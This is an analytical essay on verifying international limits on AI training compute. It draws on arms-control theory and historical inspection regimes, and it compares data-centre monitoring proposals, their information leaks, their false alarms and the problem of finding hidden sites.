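Mahley worried that inspectors visiting a drug company would learn how it kept its costs down. Rival states have more to fear, since an inspector who checks for forbidden weapons may also learn how to defeat the permitted ones. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control.

### Enough access, but not too much

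The two political scientists ask why the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016 when rivals could save money by agreeing to arm less. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, shows why agreements need inspections but not why states so often refuse them. Inspectors with enough access would catch almost any violation.

Coe and Vaynman's answer is that an agreement has to meet two requirements. Inspectors need enough access to make cheating unattractive. They must also learn so little else that their own government would rather keep the agreement than exploit what they found. A deal is possible only if

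minimum access needed for detection ≤ maximum access compatible with security.

If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of access will do, even though both sides would gain from a deal.

The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, Coe and Vaynman's condition for deterring a cheat is

[*s* + *d* × (1 − *s*)] × *R* ≥ *s* × *G* − *k*.

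Here *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *d* is the chance that inspectors detect a failed one, and *R* is the reward that the cheat loses if exposed. *G* is how much better success is than punishment, and *k* is the cost of trying. If *s* is 10%, *R* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1, *d* has to be at least 33%. If *s* doubles to 20% and nothing else changes, *d* has to be at least 87.5%.

The model assumes that a government that cheats successfully reveals its new weapon to bargain with it. That may not hold for AI, because a government could hide a secretly trained system and use it for spying. If exposure depended entirely on the inspectors, the 33% in the example would rise to 40%.

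The most monitoring a government will accept depends on what else the inspectors would see. A government that learns how to disable a rival's data centres can't credibly promise never to use that knowledge, so the rival won't let it find out. Coe and Vaynman calculate that without this problem, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and monitoring would never have to be perfect.

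Their model has no false alarms. They say a modest false-alarm rate wouldn't change the results much, but a higher one would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complied might still face punishment.

### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its programmes for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup, which the United States was trying to bring about. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them, but a search would also have revealed how his guards protected him. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of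 hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

South Africa, by contrast, voluntarily dismantled its nuclear weapons and then gave the IAEA "any time, anywhere" access in the 1990s, as Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues recount in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026). It presumably had much less to fear from anything else the inspectors might notice.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed such inspections partly because of what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", since its stocks of war material were dangerously low.

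The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 became possible after both sides changed their positions on inspections. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors might see its stealth technology. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type but reveal no technical details of the others. Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment, and that inspections would hardly affect the balance of power. AI companies may also have some secrets that would be embarrassing to reveal but would do little other harm.

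The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Secrecy may not have caused all of that spending, since the same rivals disagreed about much else. The better evidence is in government records, where British, American and Soviet officials discussed this trade-off.

### What a data centre gives away

The trade-off is worse when an inspected site holds other secrets, and a large AI data centre holds many. This table includes risks described by Daley and by Gargiulo and Kulp, as well as risks that follow from the data each check collects.

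| Monitoring | What the verifier wants to know | What else it might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip lists and location checks | How many chips there are, and where | Spare capacity, breakdowns, which sites do military work |
| Power readings and telemetry | Whether chips are training | When a laboratory runs experiments and, from detailed recordings, a model's design |
| Traffic between pods | Whether pods are training together | Busy hours, how the company divides its work among chips |
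| Attestation | Which software is running | Unrepaired security flaws, the arrival of a new model |
| Records for recomputation | Whether the declared model ran | Weights, training data, customers' questions |
| Customer lists | Who is renting the chips | Business plans, suppliers to intelligence agencies |

A company would worry about most of these leaks because its competitors could benefit from them. A state would also worry about revealing how quickly it could move chips from civilian customers to a military project.

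Even signals that contain no words can reveal text. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 24 layers. Each layer uses only 4 of its 32 parts, called experts, to process a token. Using only a record of which experts were active, a program correctly recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. Adding errors to the record reduced the leak but didn't eliminate it. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend guarding such records as carefully as the text itself.

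The experiment covered short passages and one model, and the program had a record from all 24 layers. Nuriyev and Kulp also started with the record instead of extracting it from physical measurements. An ordinary power meter would probably capture much less. But Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have recovered model designs and weights from chips' physical signals.

A verifier can reduce this risk by collecting less data. Power-based detectors don't need very fast readings to recognise training, so an agreement could ban faster recording without weakening verification much. Slow readings would still reveal when a laboratory started and finished a training run, because a run takes days or months.

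### Better analysis helps inspectors and spies

Daley argues that software that can find a forbidden training run in monitoring data will also be good at finding other things there. A series of totals could show how often a laboratory experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers, and could store the data to analyse again years later with better software. Better software can make a large difference. In Nuriyev and Kulp's results, a program that looked at each token's record separately recovered 63.1% of the tokens, while one that considered whole passages recovered 91.2%.

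Daley expects a vicious circle. A state that fears such analysis hands over less data, so the other side is less sure that the state is complying and asks for more access, which increases the fear. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Daley's example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections, which could also be used for spying. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than findings from seismology. Opponents of an agreement can always describe a new way to cheat and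 demand more certainty.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lowers both the minimum access that inspectors need and the maximum that a state can tolerate. The circle isn't inevitable, because the outcome depends on which falls faster. They credit spy satellites with making the missile limits of the 1970s possible, because neither side had to admit inspectors. Vaynman, in later work with Volpe, gives more of the credit to changes in the rockets. Better analysis of satellite images could similarly help find large data centres. Daley's warning applies more to data from inside the centres, which the owner has to agree to hand over.

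Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system must keep the answer about compliance separate from everything else it picks up. The inspected side must also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Daley wants engineers to test how much leaks when a verifier asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. He admits that nobody knows whether such a system would withstand a determined state.

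### Devices that answer yes or no

The information barriers that researchers developed for nuclear warheads are an early attempt at this. Britain and Norway worked on one between 2010 and 2015. As *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* explains, the device determines whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in a sample is above an agreed threshold. The ratio is high in weapons plutonium. The inspector learns whether the sample is above the threshold, but not the classified details of the measurement. *UK arms control verification programme*, a British government document, requires that both sides approve such equipment and that it be incapable of acquiring sensitive information or doing anything except its agreed task.

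Information barriers have a discouraging record in warhead verification. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed a system that used them, but only got as far as plutonium. Mayhew and colleagues attribute this to fading political interest and unanswered questions, including how to establish that the equipment was genuine. Britain and Norway continued the work with the United States and Sweden until 2019. These were research projects and exercises, and no treaty has yet put an information barrier into routine use on warheads.

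A device for AI could compare the size of a training run with a limit and report only "above" or "below". But if the verifier could choose a new limit each time, ten answers would narrow the range of possible sizes by a factor of 1,024, so the agreement would have to fix the question in advance. Frequent answers to a fixed question can also reveal a lot. If the example site had 78 pods and reported every day whether each had been idle, a rival would have 28,470 answers after a year and a good estimate of the site's spare capacity.

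Zero-knowledge proofs could provide a yes-or-no answer without a trusted device, if they required little enough computation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an employer who needs to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights but doesn't need to see the medical data. A Lawfare article suggests that the United States and China could use such techniques to check an AI treaty without revealing their secrets, and calls the techniques a great improvement on human inspectors.

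Human inspectors remember the secrets they see. According to AMC Insights (2026), inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000–3 million. Industry would probably want to hire the same people, so an inspector who had seen one laboratory's methods might later work for its rival.

However, a zero-knowledge proof can't hide the claim it proves. If a government proves that none of its clusters trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP this year, its rivals learn that those clusters haven't produced a new model with that much compute. Mathematical guarantees also depend on how people use them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) warns of gaps between the assumptions behind privacy-preserving audits of AI models and real conditions.

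*Make Powerful Machines Verifiable*, a forum post, proposes single-purpose machines that reveal only whether a claim is true. It argues that nobody would then have a legitimate reason to refuse a check, so a refusal "tells you everything the audit would have". Iraq is a strong counterexample to this inference. The inspections there didn't protect the country's secrets as the proposed machine would, but a government that doubted the machine would be in much the same position as Iraq. Three decades of work on information barriers suggest that such doubts are hard to remove.

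### Sealed rooms and minimal disclosure

Cankaya's sealed room, where computers repeat the work without releasing the records, protects secrets well as long as every check succeeds. When a result doesn't match, an honest company may have to open its records to show that a faulty chip caused the mismatch.

Each false alarm can therefore expose some of an honest operator's secrets. Combining evidence from many readings before raising an alarm, as Kimpson and colleagues do, would reduce the number of inspections.

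Coe and Vaynman suggest another option, a third party that sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep spies out, and the UN inspectors in Iraq reportedly failed to keep spies out. A sealed room requires less trust, because even a spy on the third party's staff would have trouble getting anything out.

Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured how much information leaked in six narrow verification tasks and found ways to reduce it. He cautions that success on separate tasks doesn't establish that a whole monitoring system could keep its secrets from a state, because combining tasks creates new leaks. For example, a power record shows when chips were used but not by whom, so adding a customer list, even one without usage times, might reveal that a defence ministry's computing had doubled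 in a week.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more optimistic. It points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. It predicts that AI chip users' other objections will largely disappear if somebody develops secure, privacy-preserving ways to check the chips. The precedents are good evidence that states would disclose where their data centres are, but weaker evidence that they would let anyone monitor the work inside.

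States can also exclude their most sensitive sites from an agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran required close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this choice. They argue that access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets, and that imperfect monitoring may have been enough to support a deal. A similar AI agreement would exclude classified clusters, which would protect military secrets but also let a state use machines like El Capitan to train a prohibited model.

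## How far can a declared-use agreement rely on these checks?

No check on an AI chip is good enough to support an agreement on its own, so the main proposals combine several. According to all of them, inspectors could start work soon, but most of the more precise tools need further development. The proposals differ on which checks an agreement should rely on most.

### Four proposals

In the design by Baker and colleagues, operators declare their large-scale work, meaning jobs that occupy thousands of high-end chips for months. The verifier must then establish that the declared computations produced the declared models and outputs, that the models have the required properties, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden ones. The paper proposes six layers of checks: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes,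 staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, if complete, should be able to establish all four points by itself. The three layers that rely on people need little preparation. The other three can probably be circumvented until engineers solve several problems, including how to build tamper-proof server enclosures and small clusters that both sides trust.

Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms as much of it as possible, and the operator shows that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. In a year, the example site's 10,000 chips provide about 88 million chip-hours. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 7 million of them, or 8%, so the operator has to account for at least 92% of the total. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, it has to account for more than 99%.

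Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, but that most other mechanisms need years of research. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG, the secure processor that would check an accelerator's work, in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They point out that more physical access can often make up for missing technology.

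*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, relies more on cryptography. It proposes a neutral data centre that the rival states would build and guard together. Operators would commit to hashes of their work, then send encrypted records to the neutral site, where software approved by both sides would check them and release only the result. The hashes could come from the trusted execution environments in current chips or from new devices on the network. A state that distrusted the chipmaker could rely on the network devices, which might take only several months of focused work to build and install. The report rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

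The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligent AI, has drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP but let companies keep running existing models. States would have 120 days to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a monitored site. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

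Under the MIRI draft, operators would also declare their workloads, and the checks could include cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip devices and reruns. If these checks didn't provide enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. The draft relies on inspectors at first because it estimates that secure on-chip tools are two to five years away.

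Aaron Scher co-wrote three of these four proposals and Miles Brundage two, so they are not independent opinions. Their timetables also assume a large effort that has hardly begun. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) described the people working on the technology in August as a small group of engineers.

### The checks at the example site

Suppose the company with 10,000 accelerators declares that they do inference only, and the verifier can use every check.

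| Check | Claim it supports | What the verifier has to trust | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed location challenges | The registered chips are at the site | The chips' secret keys | Any kind of work |
| Inspectors and cameras | The number of chips and the wiring match the declaration | The inspectors, the camera feeds | Any work that the wiring allows |
| Telemetry from the chips | The chips are doing inference | The chips, their firmware, the software that collects the readings | False readings, disguised training |
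| External power sensors | The work resembles the declared work | The sensors and the original recordings | Disguised training, a forbidden model |
| Slow links between pods | No large training run spans several pods | The devices on the cables, the search for hidden links | Small runs inside a pod, generating data for training elsewhere |
| Attestation | The chips started with approved firmware and software | The manufacturer and its keys | Unapproved work, if the software can load other code |
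| Network taps and recomputation | The declared model produced the sampled answers | The taps, the sealed room, the search for hidden links | Rare violations, harmful use of correct answers |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Potentially any claim, including purpose | The honesty of staff and their freedom to speak | Work by a small, loyal team |

Inspectors, slow links and external power sensors are probably the best combination available soon for verifying a limit on large training runs. None of these requires the verifier to trust the chips. The verifier would have to add recomputation or attestation to establish which model is running.

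### When several checks fail together

Suppose three checks each have a 50% chance of detecting a secret training run. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5%.

Checks often share a weakness. A workload classifier and a compute accounting system may use the same power sensor, so a fault in the sensor would cause errors in both. Attestation and signed telemetry may depend on keys from the same manufacturer. Cameras, seals and network taps may all depend on the same guards.

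Suppose there is a 30% chance that the company can corrupt the guards and so disable all three checks. The chance of detection then falls from 87.5% to about 61% (0.7 × 87.5%), and adding more checks that depend on those guards could never raise it above 70%. A whistleblower programme that didn't depend on the guards would raise it to 73%, even with only a 30% chance of success. A weak check that doesn't depend on the guards can therefore add more to the chance of detection than another good check that does.

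Some combinations amount to a single check because one part depends on the other. Recomputing a chatbot's answers relies on the hashes recorded by the network taps, so reruns can't make up for traffic the taps miss. Strong checks at known sites also don't help find hidden sites.

Combining checks also changes the false-alarm rate. If each of the three independent checks has a 1% false-alarm rate and the verifier acts on any alarm, the combined rate is about 3%. If the verifier waits for two alarms, the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.03%, but the chance of detecting a real violation falls from 87.5% to 50%. A sensible compromise would be for the verifier to ask questions after one alarm and demand access after two.

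### Deterring a company and deterring a state

In the basic model, cheating is deterred when *d* × *C* > *G*, where *d* is the chance of detection, *C* is the loss from being exposed and *G* is the expected gain from cheating. This assumes that the cheater keeps the gain even when caught.

If detection stops the training run in time, the cheat gains only when it escapes detection. The condition is then

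*d* × *C* > (1 − *d*) × *G*, or *d* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *C*).

The table applies both conditions to three cases with invented gains and costs.

| Cheat | *G* | *C* | Detection needed if it comes too late | Detection needed if it stops the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding a delay | 10 | 50 | 20% | 17% |
| State trying to catch up | 30 | 50 | 60% | 38% |
| State seeking a decisive lead | 100 | 50 | No chance is high enough | 67% |

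A monitor with a 40% chance of detection would deter the company whether the alarm came early or late. It would deter the state trying to catch up only if the alarm came in time, and would never deter the state seeking a decisive lead.

The penalty for exposure also depends on who can impose it. A regulator can fine a company and prosecute its managers, but a state that expects a decisive military advantage may also expect to escape most of the punishment. If the state's expected penalty fell from 50 to 20, even a monitor that could stop the run would need an 83% chance of detecting it to deter the state.

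These conditions depend on governments estimating the odds correctly and caring about the result. A leader who believes a rival is already cheating might see compliance as the bigger risk, so honest states also need good evidence that others are complying.

### Sites that nobody declared

All the technical checks in the table start with a known site. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude undeclared computing from the scope of their network-tap design. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that the proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. They consider finding hidden sites the part of verification most likely to fail as dangerous training runs get smaller.

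Satellites work well for finding large sites. In one test cited by the paper, a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, so the example site is near the detection limit in that test. Sites of that size need cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

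Sales records can help where satellites can't. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, but would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, 100 times as many as at the example site. They say that if a state was actively hiding its chips, nobody could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. That range is very uncertain, partly because intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

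*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that a country might hide about 5% of its computing power, and notes that past intelligence estimates of hidden military assets had a median error of about 15%. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million chips to China, so 5% would be about 56,000. Even a smaller hidden reserve could weaken the checks at declared sites, because the hidden and declared chips could share the work of training.

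How much hidden sites matter depends on the limit. Proposals for a strict cap on training set it between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. A hidden copy of the example site would need about eight years to reach 10^27 but only three days to reach 10^24. A high cap is therefore much easier to verify, but it may allow dangerous models. The cap would also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability drops by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take about 10^24 in just over six years.

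### Inspectors, spies and insiders

Finding hidden sites is mostly a job for people. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, including five that a state could use without another state's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. A suspicious electricity bill or chip shipment could give inspectors a reason to visit a building. But according to the paper, they would probably need activity logs from the chips to determine whether a site had done forbidden training.

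*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies inspections as ready to use now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an audit framework whose highest assurance level, which includes short-notice inspections and destructive tests of sample hardware, isn't yet feasible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends trials at leading AI companies first, so that the methods are ready for harder cases such as cooperation between the United States and China.

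Whistleblowers become more useful as a project grows. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 18% with 20 people and 87% with 200. Rewards might raise the chance of a report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and three people shared $83 million after reporting misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch. But a government running a secret project could make reports less likely by choosing loyal staff and threatening anyone who talked.

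Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three full layers of verification, although they call the effectiveness of each unclear. Harack and colleagues think such methods are too unreliable for an agreement to depend on. That seems right for declared chips, where better evidence could become available. For hidden sites there may be no better option, so an agreement would have to depend on these methods or accept the risk.

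### Detection after the model exists

Some checks are much slower than others. A power sensor may raise an alarm within seconds or hours, while recomputation might not expose a false record until weeks later. The verifier also needs time to ask questions, send inspectors and decide what to do.

Suppose all this takes two weeks. At the example site, the verifier could then stop a run of 10^25 FLOP, which takes 29 days, but not one of 10^24 FLOP, which takes three days. (The figure in MIRI's draft for the smaller run is 1.2 days on the same number of H100s, based on faster 8-bit arithmetic.) If other checks limited the secret work to 500 chips, the smaller run would take 58 days and the verifier would have enough time to stop it.

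Once a model exists, its owner can copy the weights. A state caught violating the agreement could delete a copy in front of inspectors, but it couldn't prove that no others existed. Late detection still supports punishment and may deter the next violation, but that may be of little help if the model gives its owner a decisive lead.

A state could also break the agreement openly. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the state would have to give up its large clusters or let others disable them. A state determined to build a prohibited model would probably ignore that duty, and other states could then respond only with sanctions or more forceful measures. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

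### Alarms that might be faults

Hardware fails and operators make mistakes, so a rerun that doesn't match might mean that the company used a forbidden model, or that one chip made an arithmetic error. The agreement may collapse over an innocent fault if every fault counts as a violation, but a company that cheats can blame hardware or operator error if the verifier always accepts that explanation.

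A trial period would help the two sides learn how often honest sites have unexplained mismatches. Suppose the average is five a month at each site. If the mismatches are independent, an honest site has about a 0.5% chance of 12 or more in a month. Across 100 sites, that would happen six or seven times a year, so 12 mismatches might justify an investigation but not an accusation. A cheat could also hide one or two violations a month among the ordinary mismatches.

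MIRI's rule that unverifiable chips must be powered off avoids some of these arguments. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is drawing no power much more easily than they can identify what it is computing, and nobody has to prove that the owner cheated. But a false alarm could shut down an honest company's service, and a rival could exploit the rule by repeatedly raising doubts.

### Which agreements need the most assurance?

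The less harm a single violation could do, the more an agreement can rely on imperfect checks. The table starts with the least demanding agreement.

| Agreement | What the verifier needs to know | What could be in place soon |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of large runs | Where the biggest sites are and roughly what they are doing | Declarations, satellites, occasional visits |
| Safety tests before a model's release | Whether the tested model is the one in use | Audits of companies. Checks between rival states need more work |
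| High cap on training, such as 10^27 FLOP | Whether very large clusters are training together | Inspectors, slow links and power sensors at declared sites |
| Low cap, such as 10^24 FLOP, with inference allowed | What almost every large cluster is doing, including hidden ones | Constant inspection, with unverifiable chips switched off |
| Ban on all training | Whether anyone is training, even on a few chips | Shutdown of declared clusters. Small hidden ones would remain a risk |

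Under an agreement to announce large runs, a state that hides one deprives its rivals of some warning time. Under a low cap or a ban, one secret run could give that state an advantage over everyone who complied. The strictest agreements therefore need the most reliable checks, and they also have to cover the small sites that are hardest to find.

Limits on military use are hard to place in this order, because even perfect knowledge of a computation may not reveal its purpose. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as only slightly verifiable now and still hard to verify after five years of work.

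US-Chinese diplomacy is at an earlier stage than any agreement in the table. In September 2026, US officials proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls and that China had not yet said whether it would accept. In November, President Trump and President Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

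MIRI's draft describes a possible path from such promises to a treaty. The two countries would next set up secure channels between their officials, exchange confidential information about data centres and announce large training runs in advance. They would test ways of checking what chips are doing before putting a cap into force. The advance-notice stage would be a good time to practise, because a false alarm or a missed run would do limited damage while both sides learned how often their instruments gave wrong results.
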